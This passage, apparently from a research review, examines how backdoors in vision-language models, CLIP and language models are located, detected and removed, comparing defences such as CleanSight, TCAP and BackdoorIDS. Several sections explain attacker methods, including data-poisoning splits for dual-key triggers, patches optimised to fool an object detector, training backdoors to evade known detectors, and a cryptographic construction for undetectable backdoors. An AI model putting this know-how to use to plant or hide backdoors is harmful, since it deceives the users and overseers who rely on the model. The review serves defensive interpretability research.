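| CleanSight | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Overlay (Blended) | 100% | 0% | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| CleanSight | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Warp (WaNet) | 100% | 0% | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| CleanSight | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Patch (TrojVLM) | 100% | 3.1% | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| CleanSight | Qwen3-VL-32B | Patch (BadNet) | 100% | 0% | 86.3 | 85.3 |
| CleanSight | Qwen3-VL-32B | Overlay (Blended) | 100% | 0% | 87.7 | 87.0 |

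In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CleanSight kept the attack success rate below 5% for six attacks on four datasets. TrojVLM was the hardest to stop. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its output still describes the image, so the trigger shifts attention only mildly. If so, extreme attention patterns may result partly from attacks that replace the whole answer, since the model doesn't need the rest of the image to produce the replacement.

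The pruning is probably less selective than the term suggests. The default threshold is an attention weight of 0.0001. If a head gives the image a tenth of its attention, the average image token receives 0.00017, which is above the threshold, so CleanSight may hide most of the image. When the researchers pruned clean images as well, the clean score of the model with the BadNet patch fell from 62.6 to 52.5. A threshold ten times higher also brought the ASR close to zero for all the triggers they tried, when a perfect detector picked out the triggered images. This result is better evidence that a limited set of tokens matters.

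Removing 90% of the image tokens at random left the patch trigger's attack success rate at 100%. A patch 30 pixels wide covers about nine of LLaVA's tokens, and random removal would eliminate all nine in 39% of images. If only the tokens under the patch carried the trigger's information, the backdoor should have failed in those images. Perhaps the encoder had already spread this information to other image tokens, or the language model had copied some of it to the text tokens before the pruning started.

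### Whole-image triggers and newer models

CleanSight also stopped triggers that cover the whole image, though the Hello Kitty overlay required a slightly lower threshold because it spread attention over more tokens. PurMM assumes a small local trigger. With PurMM, LLaVA had an ASR of only 5.8% even when the trigger was a logo, which blends in better than a black square.

Entropy fails on these triggers because a model can read a pattern from the whole image without concentrating its attention, so the entropy can stay as high as on a clean image or even rise. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, confirmed this and found that BYE also fails on ordinary patches in two newer models. The table gives the $F_1$ scores of BYE and the method Liu and colleagues propose instead for finding poisoned examples among science questions.

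| Model | Trigger | BYE | TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Patch | 97.9% | 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Overlay | 0% | 98.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Patch | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Overlay | 2.8% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Patch | 25.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Overlay | 15.9% | 95.0% |

For the patch in Qwen3-VL, BYE flagged nearly all the poisoned examples, but only 14.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from flagging at random. Attention collapse, as BYE measures it, is therefore not a general property of backdoored VLMs.

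TCAP splits each head's attention into three shares, for the system instructions, the image and the user's text. Only a few heads in the deeper layers responded to the trigger. Some gave more attention to the image and less to the system instructions, while others did the reverse. Averaging over all the heads in a layer mostly hides these changes. When Liu and colleagues used such averages, the $F_1$ score for the overlay in Qwen3-VL fell from 95.0% to 15.3%. That could explain why BYE, which averages over heads, fails on Qwen3-VL. CleanSight, which doesn't average over heads, brought the ASR to zero on Qwen3-VL at four sizes from 2 to 32 billion weights.

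Liu and colleagues propose that the first group of heads extracts the trigger and bypasses safety rules in the system instructions, while the second keeps the output coherent. They didn't ablate either group to test this. In their experiments, the backdoored model answered ordinary questions with "Backdoor Attack!", which required bypassing few, if any, safety rules. They also measured attention from the first generated token. If that token is already the attacker's first word, some heads may attend differently because the word is different, and the pattern would then be a result of the backdoor.

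TCAP also detected text triggers. It found every example with "Hello!" in front of the question, and its $F_1$ score was between 88% and 99.9% for a trigger defined by sentence structure, the most abstract trigger in this group of studies. The visual triggers in BYE, PurMM, CleanSight and TCAP were all added to the image, and none was a concept such as the presence of a dog. A concept would be a hard case for methods based on attention. A model should attend to the dog when the user asks about it, so high attention would not be suspicious, and hiding the dog's tokens would also remove the information needed to answer.

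### When the encoder holds the backdoor

In the studies discussed so far, the attacker did not modify the vision encoder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, studied backdoored encoders, including CLIP's and the one inside LLaVA-1.5. They report that while the trigger is active, whether it is a patch or a whole-image overlay, the encoder attends almost entirely to the trigger's features.

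Their detector divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid, masks the squares in random order and records the encoder's output vector after each step. For a clean image, the vector changes gradually. For a triggered one, it hardly changes at first, because the masked content didn't matter, and then jumps once enough of the trigger is masked to disable it. The encoder's attention returns to the ordinary content at the same point.

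To find the jump, BackdoorIDS multiplies the average distance between the first five vectors by a fixed factor and uses the result as the radius for a clustering algorithm. It classifies an image as triggered if the vectors form more than one cluster. Suppose the factor is 10. If the first five vectors of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.01, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two clusters. A clean image whose first vectors are 0.02 apart has a radius of 0.2 and probably stays in one cluster. The method ignores the last quarter of the sequence, where the vectors change abruptly even for clean images.

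This test is neat because it needs no clean data or knowledge of the trigger. But it uses only the output vectors, so its success supports the claim about jumps more directly than the claim about attention. The claim that ordinary content has almost no effect also seems too strong for CLIP in general, because He and colleagues found that some last-layer heads keep their usual roles on triggered images.

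### Changes between layers

The inconsistency between layers that *Not All Tokens Are Equal* found in backdoored models is a measure of how much each token's vector turns from one layer to the next. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $t$ in layer $l$, the inconsistency is

$$I_t^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l+1)}\big).$$

The researchers ran 250 pairs of triggered and clean inputs through a backdoored model and through a clean model trained on the same clean data. *ProjLens* had no such control. The trigger raised the inconsistency much more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. Nearly all of the increase came from the image tokens with an image trigger in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from the text tokens with a text trigger in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

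The contrast between image and text is weaker evidence than it looks. VLMs usually place the image before the question, and a token can't attend to later ones, so a trigger in the question can't change the image tokens. For the image trigger, the researchers added up the inconsistency in each group and divided by the total number of tokens. The text usually has only a few dozen tokens, so the same change per token would give the text a value more than ten times smaller.

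The result for the image tokens is still useful because those tokens can't contain information about a question that comes after them. If they behave abnormally deep inside the language model, the model is processing the trigger in a special way before the question can influence it.

The paper's method, RACER, repairs the model before deployment. It searches for the small change to the input vectors that makes the deep layers most inconsistent, then fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples to stay consistent under that change. The attack success rate fell to zero in 32 of 36 settings. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so this result doesn't show which components ran the backdoor.

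### From the image tokens to the attacker's words

PurMM and CleanSight show that the trigger's information reaches the answer from certain image tokens, since hiding those tokens stops the backdoor. They don't show that the high attention to those tokens is itself the mechanism, because hiding the tokens that hold an ordinary object, such as a cat, should also stop a model from mentioning it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the backdoor depends on a spike in attention to the trigger, because making attention to the image tokens uniform also stopped the backdoor in LLaVA, although the trigger's pixels were intact. But uniform attention would give a small patch under 2% of the attention to the image, which could make any small object, including the trigger, hard for the model to detect. They also tested backdoors trained with a penalty for uneven attention, as an attacker who knew about CleanSight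 might do. Without a defence, these backdoors worked 89% to 100% of the time, so if the penalty did make attention uniform, a backdoor can work without a spike. CleanSight stopped these attacks too, but with uniform attention nearly every image token would exceed its threshold, so it may have hidden the whole image.

In most of the CleanSight experiments, the attacker trained only the projector, so the projector must have produced image tokens that unmodified attention heads attend to strongly. The drift direction in *ProjLens* might cause this strong attention, and an easy test would be to subtract that direction and measure attention.

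It is also unclear what happens after the heads read those tokens. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to a question where the correct answer was "Yes" and the attacker's sentence started with "You". On clean images, "Yes" grew stronger from layer 11 onward. On triggered images, "You" gradually overtook it between layers 24 and 32. Blocking the image tokens after layer 12 prevents "You" from overtaking "Yes", so the model must still use information from them at that point, more than ten layers before "You" becomes visible in the logit lens.

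The logit lens might also miss an earlier signal, as the language probes in Gaperon did through most of the middle layers. Patching the vector at the answer's first position, one layer at a time, would show more reliably by which layer that vector contains enough information to produce the attacker's sentence. Ablating earlier heads and MLPs would then show which of them supplied that information.

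## How the cases compare and why multimodal backdoors are harder to explain

The table compares the eight groups of studies. The last column gives each group's strongest grade of evidence: decodable, used or explained.

| Models | Main methods | Did they need the trigger? | Where the backdoor appeared | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image classifiers | Comparing and deleting neurons, reconstructing triggers | Often not | Neurons in late layers, sometimes shared with the normal task | Used |
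| Vision transformers | Steering, removing a direction from the weights | Yes | One direction in the residual stream | Used |
| GPT-2, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 | Ablation, swapping head outputs | Yes | Early MLPs, or a few dozen attention heads | Used |
| Gaperon | Activation patching, probes, SAEs | Yes | Early heads, then the trigger's last token, then the last MLP | Close to explained, for one trigger |
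| Sleeper agents and similar models | Probes, trigger search, SAE features | Often not | A direction in the middle layers, and a small pool of shared features | Decodable for the probes, used for the features |
| CLIP | Splitting the image vector into contributions, subtracting weight changes | Mostly | Last-layer heads for patches, late MLPs for whole-image triggers | Used, mainly for patches |
| LLaVA's projector | SVD of weight changes, probes, logit lens | Yes | A few directions in the projector's weights | Used, for most of the backdoors tested |
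| VLMs, from image tokens to answer | Measuring attention, hiding tokens | Mostly not | The image tokens that hold the trigger | Used |

### What the cases share

In nearly every case, a probe or a simple comparison of activations could distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. Only a few studies ran the same test on a model without a backdoor, which means that much of this evidence reveals little about the backdoor itself.

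A few directions often control the backdoor, as in vision transformers, Llama 2, Gaperon and LLaVA's projector. Training may favour this because most attackers want the same output for every triggered input, and a shift in one fixed direction is enough to produce it. A jailbreak backdoor's answers vary, but they all depend on whether the model refuses, which a few directions largely control.

If this is right, a backdoor whose output depends on the rest of the input should need more directions. In *ProjLens*, the backdoor that injects a sentence must place it after the model's finished caption, and this was the only backdoor that removing directions didn't clearly weaken. But the caption score used in that test isn't enough to show whether the explanation is right.

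### Where they differ

The studies disagree most about where backdoors are located, partly because each team looked in a different place. For example, *ProjLens* trained only the projector, and Yu and colleagues scored only attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* found that a backdoor's location can also change within one model.

Many of the studies also found a difference between local and global triggers, but they don't all separate the two in the same way. In CLIP, patches differed from triggers that cover the whole image. In the vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, the Hello Kitty overlay behaved like a patch even though it covers the whole image, because it looks the same every time.

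*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on two VLMs, complicates the division further. With about 1% of the data poisoned, an overlay made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse 97.3% of the time, but neither a patch nor a faint regular pattern over the whole image ever did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rates were 64.3% for the overlay, 5.2% for the patch and 14.0% for the pattern. The area a trigger covers is therefore only one of several properties that matter. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that the overlay does well because the model can recognise it from any part. The evidence is a few saliency maps, which are spread out for the overlay and concentrated for the patch.

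### One backdoor, three possible networks

Patching every layer of a language model covers the whole model, but a VLM consists of three networks in a row, and *BackdoorVLM* shows that an attacker doesn't need any particular one of them. The paper fine-tuned different parts of LLaVA on data with a patch trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. The table gives the ASR for five kinds of output. "Wrong concept" means the model misnames a particular thing, and "wrong image" means it describes a picture of the attacker's choice.

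| Part trained | Refusal | Injected sentence | Jailbreak | Wrong concept | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

For refusals and jailbreaks, training the encoder alone works as well as training the language model alone. Training the encoder works better for making the model respond as if it had been given a different picture, while training the language model works better for swapping one concept for another.

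The last row is the hardest to explain. A fully trained model refuses 99.9% of the time when it sees the patch, but we can't tell from this which part learned to refuse. Researchers could restore the original encoder, projector or language model one at a time and measure the ASR again. Some doubt would remain, because if the three parts have adapted to one another, as they may have, replacing any of them could break the backdoor.

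Published attacks also train different parts of the model. Five of the ten listed in *BackdoorVLM* train only the adaptor between the encoder and the language model, three train the language model and projector, one trains the encoder, and one trains everything. The studies of attention differ in the same way. Zhang and colleagues mostly attacked the projector, whereas Rong and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, so they may disagree about layers partly because they studied different backdoors.

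CLIP has a smaller version of the problem. According to *Beyond Native Success*, some attacks depend on the score that compares image and text, or on a combination of components, rather than on one encoder. For these attacks, splitting the image vector into parts would not fully explain the backdoor.

### Why patching is harder with images

With Gaperon, researchers could patch between a real trigger and a fake one of the same length, across only nine token positions. Making a clean and a triggered copy of an image is just as easy, but the steps after that are harder.

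One difficulty is the number of positions to test. Testing nine tokens in each of 32 layers takes 288 runs per prompt, while testing all 576 of LLaVA's image tokens in a 32-layer language model takes 18,432. An overlay may also spread its signal across so many tokens that restoring any single one has no effect. The researcher then has to patch groups of tokens, and there are far too many possible groups to try.

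It is also harder to choose a control when the trigger is a style. A patch of a different colour is a reasonable control for a green patch, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an oil-painting style. A watercolour style also changes the edges, colours and texture, and the encoder may represent watercolours in its own way.

Image tokens also have no fixed vocabulary. A researcher can replace one word with another and still have an input the model might normally receive, but adding noise to an image token can produce a vector that no real image would. The choice between noise and ordinary words already affected the results in Gaperon.

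These problems mostly concern the image tokens. A VLM, like a text-only model, has one vector per layer at the position where the answer starts, so the final part of the path should be no harder to trace.

### Triggers that need both an image and a question

Some backdoors are possible only in multimodal models. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) built models to misbehave only when the image and the question both contain a trigger. In one example, the model answers "wallet" to any question that starts with "consider" if the image has a small patch in the centre.

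When every poisoned example contained both triggers, the models usually learned to respond to only one of them, mostly the word, instead of learning this rule. Walmer and colleagues therefore divided the poisoned data into three equal parts. One part had both triggers and the attacker's answer, and the other two each had a single trigger and the correct answer.

The visual trigger had a further problem. These models see an image only through a frozen object detector, which passes on features for 36 regions and may ignore an unfamiliar patch. The researchers adjusted the patch $p$ until the detector reported a chosen object with a chosen attribute:

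$$\min_p\; L_{\text{object}}(p) + 0.1\, L_{\text{attribute}}(p).$$

The detector classified the most effective patch as purple flowers. With such patches, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, offer a way to measure how far a backdoor combines its two triggers. Let $v(S)$ be the strength of the attacker's output when the set of triggers $S$ is present, with $I$ for the image trigger and $T$ for the text trigger. The text trigger's share is its average contribution with and without the other trigger,

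$$\phi_T = \tfrac12\big[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(I,T) - v(I)\big],$$

and the image trigger's share $\phi_I$ has the same form. The interaction is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects:

$$\text{interaction} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\emptyset).$$

If $v$ is 1 when the backdoor works and 0 when it doesn't, three ideal backdoors have these values:

| The backdoor responds to | Image share | Text share | Interaction |
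|---|---|---|---|
| Both triggers together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Text trigger only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues applied this to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions. They tried three pairs of triggers, three poisoning rates and two ways of poisoning, and the result was always close to the last row. The text trigger accounted for at least 84% of the effect, and the interaction was negative, between −0.006 and −0.22.

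In half of these settings, the poisoned examples contained both triggers, apparently without the counterexamples that Walmer and colleagues needed, so it isn't surprising that the model ignored one of them. The result is more striking in the other half, where the image trigger could appear alone with the attacker's output and the model still learned little from it.

*BackdoorVLM* found the same imbalance in VLMs that answer in text. With 1% poisoning, several attacks that used both triggers made LLaVA refuse 100% of the time when only the text trigger was present, but never with only the image trigger. In one concept-swapping attack, however, the text trigger worked 47.7% of the time, the image trigger 8.3% and the pair 62.5%. By the formula above, the interaction is about 7 percentage points, so this model combined the two triggers slightly.

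Researchers who measure attack success rate only with both triggers present can therefore mistake a text backdoor for a multimodal one. Someone who then looked for the visual part of the mechanism might find nothing because that part doesn't exist.

Nobody seems to have traced a real dual-key backdoor through a model's components. Such a backdoor doesn't have to contain a component that detects both triggers together. Suppose each trigger adds 1 to the model's activation along some direction, and the attacker's output appears when the total exceeds 1.5. Removing either contribution stops the backdoor, so an ablation study that looked at only one could mistake it for the whole mechanism. Researchers would need to patch each signal separately and then both together. In LLaVA, they could start at the tokens of the question's trigger, because the image tokens come before the question and the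 two signals can't combine inside the language model any earlier.

### Tools, test models and the focus on attacks

Lin and colleagues found in their survey that many methods for language models also work on multimodal models with moderate adjustments. But researchers had used causal methods much less on multimodal models, and the vectors inside a vision encoder don't correspond to words. Probing requires labelled examples and a new classifier for each concept and model, so it becomes a lot of work when there are two kinds of input to cover.

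Researchers studying language models also have better shared material. Antoun and colleagues released their SAEs for Gaperon, so others can study the same backdoors without training new SAEs. *SafeSeek* (2026) searches for the circuits behind safety-related behaviour by learning which parts of a language model to keep and which to switch off.

Multimodal researchers can already study TrojVQA, a set of 840 clean and backdoored models published by Walmer and colleagues, which took over 4,000 hours of GPU time to produce. Those models have between 23 and 210 million weights, not counting the detector, and their design predates LLaVA, so findings about them may not apply to models like LLaVA. The *BackdoorVLM* researchers have promised to release their backdoored versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, which would be closer to what Gaperon provides for text.

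Most research so far has focused on attacks. *ProjLens* criticizes this focus, noting that the literature is mainly about designing stealthier triggers and better poisoning strategies. Researchers need only an attack success rate (ASR) to show that an attack works, and they can measure it without examining the model's internals.

The attacks are also hard to compare. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026) examined 16 papers on multimodal backdoors and found that 14 used their own datasets. Only a quarter justified their assumptions about what the attacker can do, and definitions of attack success rate (ASR) varied. Sixteen papers is a small sample, but *BackdoorVLM* describes the same inconsistency in threat models.

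Small differences in set-up can determine whether a model learns a backdoor at all. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger never made LLaVA refuse at a poisoning rate of about 1%, but it did so 99.3% of the time at 5%, with the same parts of the model trained. Two teams studying a patch trigger in LLaVA could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* gives the example of BadCLIP, an attack whose success rate falls almost to zero in some studies and hardly changes in others. The paper attributes this to differences in data and prompts and argues that the reported gains largely disappear under identical conditions, but it gives no figures for this. Some differences between defences are real, however, since Abdelraheem and colleagues found a large gap between two defences on the same backdoored CLIP model.

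### Limits that apply to every model

Other obstacles also arise in text-only models. Most experiments that located a backdoor's mechanism started from a known trigger, and experiments that didn't need one mainly detected or disabled the backdoor. An attacker who knows which detector a defender will use can also train the backdoor to evade it.

There is a theoretical limit as well. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier $\tilde h$ and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can turn any application $x$ into a nearly identical one $x'$, perhaps by altering the last digits of the requested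 amount, so that

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

where the two possible outputs are 1 and −1. A rejected application becomes an approved one.

The paper proves two results of very different scope. The first applies to any classifier but assumes the bank can only submit inputs and see outputs. The company adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help anyone create new ones. This result doesn't guarantee that the check stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

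The other result covers a bank that has all the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the other uses random Fourier features, which are cosines of randomly weighted sums of the input. In both cases, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

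A single cosine shows roughly how random numbers can carry a backdoor. Suppose a feature is $\cos(2\pi\, g\cdot x)$, and the company chooses $g$ so that $g \cdot s = \tfrac12$ for a secret vector $s$. Then

$$\cos\big(2\pi\, g\cdot(x+s)\big) = \cos\big(2\pi\, g\cdot x + \pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi\, g\cdot x\big).$$

If this holds for every feature, adding $s$ to any input reverses the classifier's score. The difficult part is choosing vectors that meet this condition and still look random. The proof shows that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell these vectors from truly random ones.

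Neither result shows that someone with a transformer's weights can't find its backdoor, and neither covers poisoning, the usual method in the studies compared above. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to leave detectable traces and cite the spectral method of Tran and colleagues as a reason.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result in the defender's favour. It concerns backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The argument is short. A backdoored model is itself a classifier of triggers, since one can give it an input and see whether it produces the attacker's output. If $S$ is the attacker's labelled sample and $B$ is 1 when that output appears, this classifier is

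$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big).$$

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one rule, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in a secret position. Attackers installed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results and check the remainder after division by 1,024. Attackers and defenders both scored about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised much of their training data but couldn't apply the rule to new lists.

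The theorem assumes a supply of labelled triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The recovered classifier is a second neural network, and it may be no easier to interpret than the first.

The theorem doesn't apply to attackers who write weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer so that even a defender with all the weights can't find an input that activates the backdoor. A defender might easily locate such a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it, which would rule out nearly every experiment in the table.

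### Is the gap only a matter of effort?

Multimodal backdoors may be harder to explain simply because research on them is newer. Lamparth and Reuel published their work on GPT-2 in 2023, but no one traced a text backdoor from trigger to output until 2026, and that was in a model whose trigger was public and whose output was harmless. *ProjLens* and most of the studies of attention in VLMs also date from 2026. At that rate, the multimodal work may be only two or three years behind the work on text.

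This argument is largely convincing. More work could fix the shortage of tools and test models, the inconsistent datasets and the preference for studying attacks, and the 2026 studies show that methods developed for text models can produce results in VLMs. Hiding a few image tokens now stops many backdoors that nobody could have located a few years earlier.

The sceptic is less persuasive about the structure of the models. More research won't change the fact that these models combine three networks, or that an artistic style used as a trigger has no natural control. Recent studies also tend to cover one stage each, such as the projector or the image tokens, so more of them won't close the gap unless some examine the same backdoored model.

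The Gaperon work suggests how to do that. A team could train a VLM to answer in French whenever an image contains a certain patch, then publish the weights and the trigger for others to study. Researchers could restore the original encoder, projector and language model in turn to narrow down where the backdoor is, then use activation patching to trace it backwards from the first French word to the image tokens.
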